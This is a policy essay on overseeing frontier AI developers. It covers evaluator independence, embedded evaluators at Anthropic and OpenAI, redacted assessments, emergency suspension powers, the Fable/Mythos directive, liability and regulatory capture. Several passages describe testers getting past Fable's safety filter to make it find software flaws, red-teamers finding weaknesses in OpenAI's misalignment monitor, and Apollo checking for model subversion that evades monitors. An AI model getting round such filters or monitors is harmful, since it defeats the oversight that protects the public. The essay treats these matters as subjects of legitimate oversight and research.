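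Occasional rechecks are much less useful when there are so few developers. If officials recheck a random 20% of audits, an auditor who falsifies five of them has a 67% chance of being caught at least once. In Gujarat an auditor might do five audits in a few months, but an evaluator who examines one frontier developer a year would need five years to do as many. Officials should therefore recheck part of every frontier audit. Few organisations can do this work, so even if evaluators were assigned at random, companies could more easily predict which one they would get, and the same evaluator would soon return to the same developer.

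Pollution auditors knew where the chimneys were, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that a dataset or an internal model exists. Assigning an auditor doesn't solve this problem, so Trahan's combination of guaranteed access and government assignment suits AI better than assignment alone.

### Ties between evaluators and developers

The voluntary system of late 2026 has at least some of the features that Duflo and colleagues removed. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, a practice that experts have criticised, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Some evaluators also have business with the companies they assess.

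Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The announcement doesn't describe this investment as a fee to Accenture, but Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

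Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The money would matter more to Faculty, which is much smaller. Accenture has a larger conflict of interest because it also sells Claude to its clients. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would therefore hurt one of Accenture's products. Anthropic defends the choice by citing Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful for testing products but less useful for judging whether a model might sabotage its successor.

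Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that this arrangement barely meets. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself would prefer pooled or government funding. A levy could provide that funding. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with annual revenue of $70 billion would pay $70 million a year, roughly what donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026.

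METR has weaker financial ties to the developers. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR also uses these for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew them, it could stop much of the work that METR's donors support, though it would not bankrupt METR. This dependence is hard to avoid as long as access is voluntary and companies can withdraw it.

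Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Few people understand frontier models without having worked for or alongside a developer, so a ban on former employees would exclude many of the best evaluators. A waiting period before evaluators can assess a former employer, or join a company they have just assessed, would exclude fewer of them. Shares in a developer are easier to deal with, because evaluators can sell them.

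OpenAI's evaluators raise similar questions about independence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025. Goodfire may do excellent technical work, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

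Evaluators have responded to the charge that they are too close to the companies partly by proposing stricter rules for themselves. A group of them said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture's joint business group would appear to break that rule. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

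METR's published criticism of Anthropic is also good evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either criticism, but they provide little evidence about how an evaluator with a commercial contract to lose would behave.

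### What the evaluators could see and say

Anthropic gives outsiders three levels of access. At the first, they do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. METR is at the third level, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. CNA reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

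Six METR employees have had offices, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For the same reason, the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The precaution is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

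Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Banks do pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, so examiners can be independent even when the industry funds them, as long as the companies don't control who receives the money.

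At OpenAI, the evaluators have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, records of its actions and the alarms it set off. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months checking whether training rewarded subversion, whether models have attempted it and whether monitors would notice. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

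Apollo also faces an unusual limit on what it can publish. It can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

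Much of what outside evaluators have published since September came from projects outside the embedded programme. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI did not sign its embedding agreements until more than three weeks later. METR's most important publication, its November assessment of Anthropic, was also outside that programme, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

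For this assessment, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and held about 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and thought that the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up. It would not have been surprised by a true overall figure of 1.3 or 3.

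The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with it, but METR found them hard to interpret. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as more data arrived. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. More complete information might therefore change the forecast more than the estimate of what has already happened.

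The public saw far less than METR did. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The redactions were much heavier than in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from noted exceptions, no information redacted from that report was important to its conclusions.

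METR's access revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower, but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible for that indicator, but it left out how close the company might be to a factor of two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

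McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but not from a regulator who can protect secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

A law could make that unnecessary by requiring evaluators to send their complete reports to the Under Secretary and the company on the same day. The company could then ask for redactions in the public version, and the Under Secretary would decide which to allow. Officials would also have to protect the files at least as well as the developer does, since a complete report on how a leading company speeds up its research would be almost as attractive to a foreign intelligence service as the company's model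 weights.

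## When a government may block or delay a model

A complete evaluation is of little use unless somebody can act on it. Governments have, or are seeking, five powers over developers. From weakest to strongest, these are the powers to fine a developer, order it to fix a specific fault, suspend a model in an emergency, withhold approval for a release, and prohibit a whole class of models. The stronger powers can prevent more harm but do more damage when officials misuse them.

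### Fines and corrective orders

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a market leader with $70 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $2.1 billion. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets most of its penalties at up to $1 million per violation per day, so one continuing violation would take almost six years to reach that amount. The company takes in about $190 million a day and could treat the American fine as a minor business expense.

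A fine alone may leave the fault in place. A corrective order requires the developer to repair it, usually while the model stays in use. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request.

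The American bill is weaker on this point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that under the June draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. The July version gives a very large developer 14 days to tell its verifier what it has done or intends to do about a fault. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the penalties in that part of the bill are mainly for failing to cooperate and report. The Under Secretary's rules must also cover when corrective action is mandatory. This might fill the gap, though Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general clauses.

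Suppose a verifier finds that a company monitors only 60% of its internal model use, and the company promises to fix this next year. The verifier can call the promise inadequate, but unless the danger is imminent, nobody has a clear power to make the company move faster. Fathom therefore wants the government to have tools it can use earlier. Officials would probably learn about more faults under Trahan's November revisions, but they would also need an explicit power to order repairs by a set date.

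### Emergency suspension

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience is a crime. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an order can be limited to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or can depend on whether a specified safeguard is in place.

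The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this means that only the risk has to be present, even if the harm is years away. An official could use that reading to suspend almost any powerful model. A developer's lawyers would argue that the catastrophe itself must be near. Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring evidence that serious harm might occur before a corrective order could take effect.

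The SAFE AI Act outline includes a similar power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in the words of Jacobs, one of its sponsors. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Any emergency power depends on this ability, because a company can't obey an order to stop a model unless its staff can find and stop every running copy.

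### Approval before release and prohibition

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in September 2025, would keep an advanced model off the market until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the tests would include red-teaming, in which evaluators attack a model to find its weaknesses. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no progress since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

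In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a different arrangement, in which developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, and the negotiators had published no text. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz led the talks with Amy Klobuchar. In January, Thune will lose his position as majority leader and Cruz his position as committee chair, so the draft may change considerably if it survives.

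If officials only have the power to block models, a model can go on sale unless they act, whereas an approval requirement keeps it off the market until they approve it. Suppose an agency can review five models a year and developers finish 12. An approval rule would delay the other seven, whether or not they are dangerous, but a blocking rule would let them go on sale without a review. An approval rule therefore needs a well-staffed agency and a deadline for its decisions, while a blocking rule needs a way to pick out the models most likely to be dangerous.

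Amodei's November outline calls for independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Bullock pointed out that the bill Anthropic promoted in October would let the government use that authority only when catastrophic harm is imminent, as Common Dreams reported. Officials might then have to allow the sale of a model that failed a safety test if they couldn't show that such harm was imminent.

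The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas). It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the government puts comprehensive federal regulations in place. A divided Congress could therefore prolong the pause for years by failing to agree on those regulations.

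The best argument for a ban is that nobody can reliably judge individual models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. A ban would spare officials some of these judgements, but they would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent. That would be hard because existing models already do better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Officials would also have to decide before or during training, because if they waited until a model was finished, the developer might already have built what the law prohibits.

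### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government took a model off the market without any of these proposed powers. Trump's executive order of 2 June set out a voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Classified benchmarks of hacking ability would determine which models qualified for review. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) noted that the order stated it did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

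On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was based on export-control law, which the government uses to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, which includes an interview with Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook.

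Fable and Mythos have the same base model, but Anthropic trained Fable to refuse harmful requests and put a separate filter in front of it. Mythos had fewer restrictions and was never available to the general public. Stamos traced the directive to tests by Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models in its data centres. The testers found ways past Fable's filter and got the model to find individual software flaws and write short programs that demonstrated them. Amazon did not claim that Fable had searched a huge program for hours and then written a complete attack, the kind of work at which Mythos excels.

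Stamos organised an open letter in which cybersecurity leaders asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse the directive. They argued that several public models could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do. Stamos named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus models and some Chinese ones, and said that GPT-5.5 had no comparable filter. If he is right, attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable. His argument is weaker for Mythos, which he accepts is almost certainly the best model for finding software flaws, but the test that prompted the directive was of Fable.

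Defenders lost access along with everyone else. Stamos said a hospital's security officer could no longer use Fable, and that the disruption would have been much worse if the model had been on sale for more than about a week. Hendrix said foreign governments also began to question whether they could rely on American AI if the US government might withdraw it case by case.

The government gave way after long private negotiations. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on government control of AI, reports that Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate how its filters made Fable refuse dangerous requests before the administration accepted the model's release. It was reasonable to discuss these filters, but because the talks were private, other developers couldn't learn what level of protection the government would accept.

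Bullock objects that officials improvised, using possibly doubtful legal powers not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. He leaves open whether the directive itself was wise. He also notes that senior officials had considered licensing frontier models much as the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. Under a licensing law, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to prove.

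### The unpublished federal framework

In August the administration presented the voluntary framework required by the 2 June order to industry leaders in a closed White House briefing, but did not publish it. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework applies only to closed models and has no clear means of enforcement. Gizmodo also wrote that the order required the framework itself to be classified, but CyberScoop and Mondaq describe only the benchmarks as classified. The government has a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. That reason doesn't justify hiding who must be reviewed, how long a review may take or what officials may ask for afterwards.

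The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. Leicht argues that developers cooperate partly because they worry about what the administration would do if they refused, and the June directive gave them good reason to worry. A company may therefore comply with an informal request to delay a model even if it thinks the request is mistaken. It has no formal order to appeal, and the public may never learn of the request.

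### Limits on official discretion

The Fable case shows why a government's power to block models needs a stated standard. The officials apparently reacted to someone getting past a filter. A good standard would have required them to ask how much extra harm an attacker could do as a result, and whether removing this one model would prevent it. Anthropic would also have benefited, because it could have shown that it met the standard instead of guessing what would satisfy the administration.

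Officials should also have to show the developer their evidence, before the order takes effect if time allows. Hendrix noted that independent researchers who analysed Amazon's report concluded that Fable had not produced working attack code. If the Department of Commerce had been required to answer that point first, it might have chosen a narrower measure, such as a deadline for improving the filter. When officials can't safely publish evidence, they can still show it to a judge and to company lawyers with security clearances.

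The FRONTIER Act has several of these protections. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can also ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. With these rights, Anthropic would not have had to prove in the June negotiations that its model was safe enough to return.

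An appeal does little good if the order ends before the appeal is decided. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days even without a renewal, and by then competitors may have released better models. The law should therefore set a deadline for the hearing, perhaps ten days, and end a provisional order automatically if the government misses it. Automatic expiry also helps a developer when officials privately accept that an order was a mistake but don't want to admit it by lifting the order.

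The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still issue an order like the June directive by using export controls and giving a different reason, such as keeping advanced technology from a rival country. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the same protections to any order that in effect takes a frontier model off the American market, whatever its stated purpose.

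### From the companies to the executive

Leading companies have a lot of power over who can use the strongest models. A government that can block those models takes some of this power away, but may concentrate it further in the hands of a single administration. Stamos offered two explanations for the June directive. Officials may have been sincerely worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, or they may have wanted an excuse to punish a company that had not submitted politically. He had no proof of the second. Because there was no published standard or hearing, outsiders couldn't easily tell which was right, and other companies had a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

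Leicht thinks such power could last. He argues that governments usually restrict access to AI hastily and later lift only some of the restrictions. He thinks companies will accept a great deal of control to keep competing, because the government could disrupt the data centres and investment they need. The government could then use the best models to monitor everyone else's chips and software, which would make its control harder to undo. He expects governments to tighten control in any case, and wants them to divide it between civilian and intelligence agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

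The current bills only partly divide the power to block or delay a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would make one cabinet member consult two other senior officials, but the president appoints all three. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year, but one presidential appointee would still decide whether to issue an order. Congress could divide the power more effectively by letting the Secretary issue a short provisional order alone but requiring a licensed verifier or an independent technical panel to approve a final one.

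Sole discretion is also a problem when officials don't want to act. Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A president could also protect a friendly company by ignoring the evidence against it. The bill requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. It should also require the Secretary to reply in writing by a set date and send the reply to Congress. State attorneys general who opt in offer some protection against inaction, because they could sue for the bill's ordinary penalties.

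### Weighing two kinds of error

Officials can block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Suppose a delay costs society $2 billion in lost medical research, software repairs and other benefits, and might avert a $100 billion loss. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than two percentage points, because 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. Cutting the probability from 5% to 2% would be enough, but cutting it from 2% to 1% would not. If society couldn't recover from the loss, a smaller reduction might justify the delay, because officials can end a mistaken delay.

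Whether a delay is worth its cost also depends on how officials choose which models to delay. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing the $100 billion loss, and a delay costing $2 billion gives the developer enough time to remove the danger. Suppose also that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Expected loss averted per model if officials delay every model | Expected loss averted per delayed model if they delay only flagged ones |
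|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 4% | $0.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2% | $0.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Delaying every model does more good than harm only if more than one in ten is dangerous. Delaying only the models that a test flags does more good than harm if 2% of all models are dangerous, but not if 1% are. Even at 2%, 86% of the flagged models would be harmless. A power to delay only flagged models is therefore much easier to justify than a general delay, as long as the test works.

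No one knows whether the true share is 1% or 2%. Suppose developers have released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe. If each model had the same chance of causing one, that record would be consistent with a chance as high as 9.5%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Ruling out a chance above 2% would take about 150 releases without a catastrophe. By then the early models would be far weaker than the latest, so their record would be poor evidence of current risks.

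Δ*p* is harder to estimate than the danger of the model, because it also depends on what attackers and defenders do during the delay. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, removing Fable barely lowered the probability of a major cyberattack. The removal may even have raised that probability by taking a useful tool away from defenders. The people who make the estimates also have incentives that could bias them. An official has reason to favor delay, because he may lose his job if he lets a dangerous model through, while few people will blame him for a medical discovery that came three months late. A developer has reason to favor release, because it loses money every day that its model is off the market.

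### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards

Liability requires less forecasting than approval before release. The developer can release a model without permission but has to pay for any harm the model causes. That gives it a reason to take sensible precautions, and it can usually choose them better than officials can because it knows the model better. Harmless models face no delay, and an administration can't use a damages claim to keep a rival's model off the market for months.

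The duty of care in the Senate draft could work this way, although it was unclear whether victims could sue or only the government could enforce it. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If $300 million of extra monitoring would have cut the probability of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point, it would have prevented $1 billion in expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would probably have been negligent.

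Suppose the developer has only $20 billion. It can't lose more than that however large the damages are, so the monitoring would save it just $200 million in expected payments. It would be better off skipping the precaution, even though society would be worse off. Developers with weaker finances have a stronger temptation to do this, so liability would restrain a rich leading company more than a new competitor taking the same risk. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people, and even one worth $1 trillion might struggle to pay $100 billion, because most of its value is in its shares, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

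Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they were poor. But insurers also have limited funds, and with no past catastrophes to study, they would have as much trouble setting a price as officials have setting a standard. High premiums could also keep small developers out of the market.

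Victims may also struggle to prove their case. A hacker will try to hide having used a model, and several models may have helped with the same attack. The developer can argue that the criminal alone was responsible. Mandatory logs and incident reports would help victims, so liability works better alongside regulation than in place of it. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for both liability rules and a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

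Approval before release makes most sense for the few models that might cause losses greater than any developer could pay, while liability can deal with smaller harms. A developer should remain liable after approval, especially if it withheld evidence or ignored a fault it discovered later. Otherwise it would have little financial reason to keep looking for problems after release.

The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers too much protection. It makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except when its wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, however careless the assessment had been. Some protection is reasonable, since no small auditing firm could pay for a catastrophe and few would take the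 work if they were fully liable. Congress could instead cap a careless verifier's liability at, say, ten times its annual fee, an amount the firm could insure against but would still want to avoid paying.

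## Whether safety rules protect the leading companies from competition

Developers need money to pay for audits, carry insurance or wait for approval, and the leading companies have the most of it. Some critics conclude that safety rules would shield these companies from smaller rivals, and suspect that this is why some of them ask for regulation. Their argument has five steps:

1. Complying with a safety rule has a fixed cost, roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one.
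2. The cost therefore takes a larger share of a small company's money.
3. The leading companies help write the rules.
4. They use their influence to get rules that they can meet and their rivals can't.
5. The rules keep rivals small or out of the market, which makes the leading companies more powerful.

Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who accused the big laboratories of building a moat, holds a version of this view. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion article, applies it to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic would accept voluntarily but wants governments to impose on its competitors too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that technology companies often shape the rules they call for, turning public fears into "private moats". It considers regulatory capture more likely where technology changes quickly,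 companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI.

### Raising rivals' costs, and the bootleggers and Baptists

The economic theory behind the argument dates from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A company can attack a rival by selling below cost, but it loses money until the rival gives up. The company may do better by raising the rival's costs. If a rule adds a dollar to the cost of each item the rival sells, the rival has to raise its prices or sell less, and the company gains immediately, even if the rival survives.

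This version of the theory concerns variable costs, which grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that most of the traditional literature does too. An annual audit, by contrast, is mostly a fixed cost. A developer that has already paid for one has little reason to charge more for each answer its model gives, but an investor who expects the expense may decide not to fund a new developer. The argument about AI therefore mainly concerns which developers enter the market and stay in it.

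The economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules can win public support. When he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics, but he met industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares them to bootleggers, who profit when the law closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays and quietly support it. Baptists support the same law for moral reasons, which makes it respectable.

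In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that private interests usually care about a rule's details. Bootleggers want legal sellers closed on Sundays, but they don't want people to stop drinking. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States welcomed the requirement because it removed a reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Most environmental groups also welcomed it.

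### How much compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published an official estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 costs a frontier developer. The available estimates are for other rules and vary widely. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. For a $300 million frontier model, 17% would be up to $51 million, while €400,000 would be less than 0.2% of the total. Neither estimate is specific to frontier models, so they are weak evidence for or against the claim that safety rules protect the leading companies.

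California estimated that the risk assessments in its privacy rules would cost affected businesses a total of $89 million to $354 million in the first year, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The state assumed an average wage of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. At that rate, $10 million would pay about 85 people full time for a year, far more than a developer should need to write a safety framework and a few reports. Testing a frontier model takes better-paid specialists and a lot of computing, so $10 million could be too low for a law that requires such testing.

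The state also expected later assessments to cost only 15% to 30% as much as those in the first year. If frontier rules follow this pattern, most of the expense comes at the start, when a newcomer can least afford it. SB 53 probably adds little expense for the leading companies, even at the start. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers comply with the law's reporting duty if they already disclose the required information in their system or model cards, the documents they publish with new models.

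Suppose that complying with a law costs each developer $10 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for three companies, and what changes if the law exempts the smallest company or if all three pay into a common fund.

| Annual revenue | Each company pays $10 million | Exemption up to $500 million | Common fund of $30 million, paid in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
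| $70 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| $40 million | 25% | 0% | 0.04% |

The critics are right that, without an exemption, complying costs small companies a far larger share of their revenue. A revenue exemption solves this for the smallest company but not for the middle one, which pays about 140 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does. The middle company may also be the leader's most serious challenger. It is unlikely to keep its revenue below $500 million to avoid the $10 million cost, since growing by 10% would bring in another $50 million, but the cost leaves it less to spend on catching up.

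A common fund removes the difference, because the largest company pays nearly all of the $30 million. The fund can pay for outside audits and tests, but each developer would still need its own security and monitoring staff. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests varying the duties themselves, an approach borrowed from banking rules. Small and open-source projects would avoid heavy compliance, and the most demanding requirements would apply to laboratories whose failure could endanger the whole AI sector.

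Exemptions can also weaken safety, as the example of the laboratory with no revenue shows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" for the current AI market. SB 53 only partly exempts smaller frontier developers, which must still publish a transparency report with each new model, according to National Law Review.

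### Computing and delay

Comparing compliance costs with revenue overstates the burden on a start-up, because start-ups mostly spend investors' money. The start-up with $40 million in revenue spends $300 million a year on research, so a $10 million compliance bill would add about 3% to that.

The cost of computing is a much higher barrier. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. By August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) put frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions and cited projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. At those projected prices, $10 million is at most 1% of the cost of one model. Even if lawmakers abolished every safety rule, few new companies could afford to reach the frontier.

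A delay can cost a start-up much more than paperwork does. If it has to wait 75 days for approval to release its first model, it will spend about $62 million on research at its usual rate before it can sell anything. Some of that work will be useful later, but its investors must pay for it now. A leading company also loses money when its new model is late, but it can keep selling the old one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules, notes that several analyses have warned of this kind of market concentration. The second step of the critics' argument is therefore most convincing for rules that require approval before release and least convincing for the reporting duties in current state laws.

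### Lobbying and election spending in 2026

The leading companies try to influence the rules. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, each a quarterly record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' different accounting methods.

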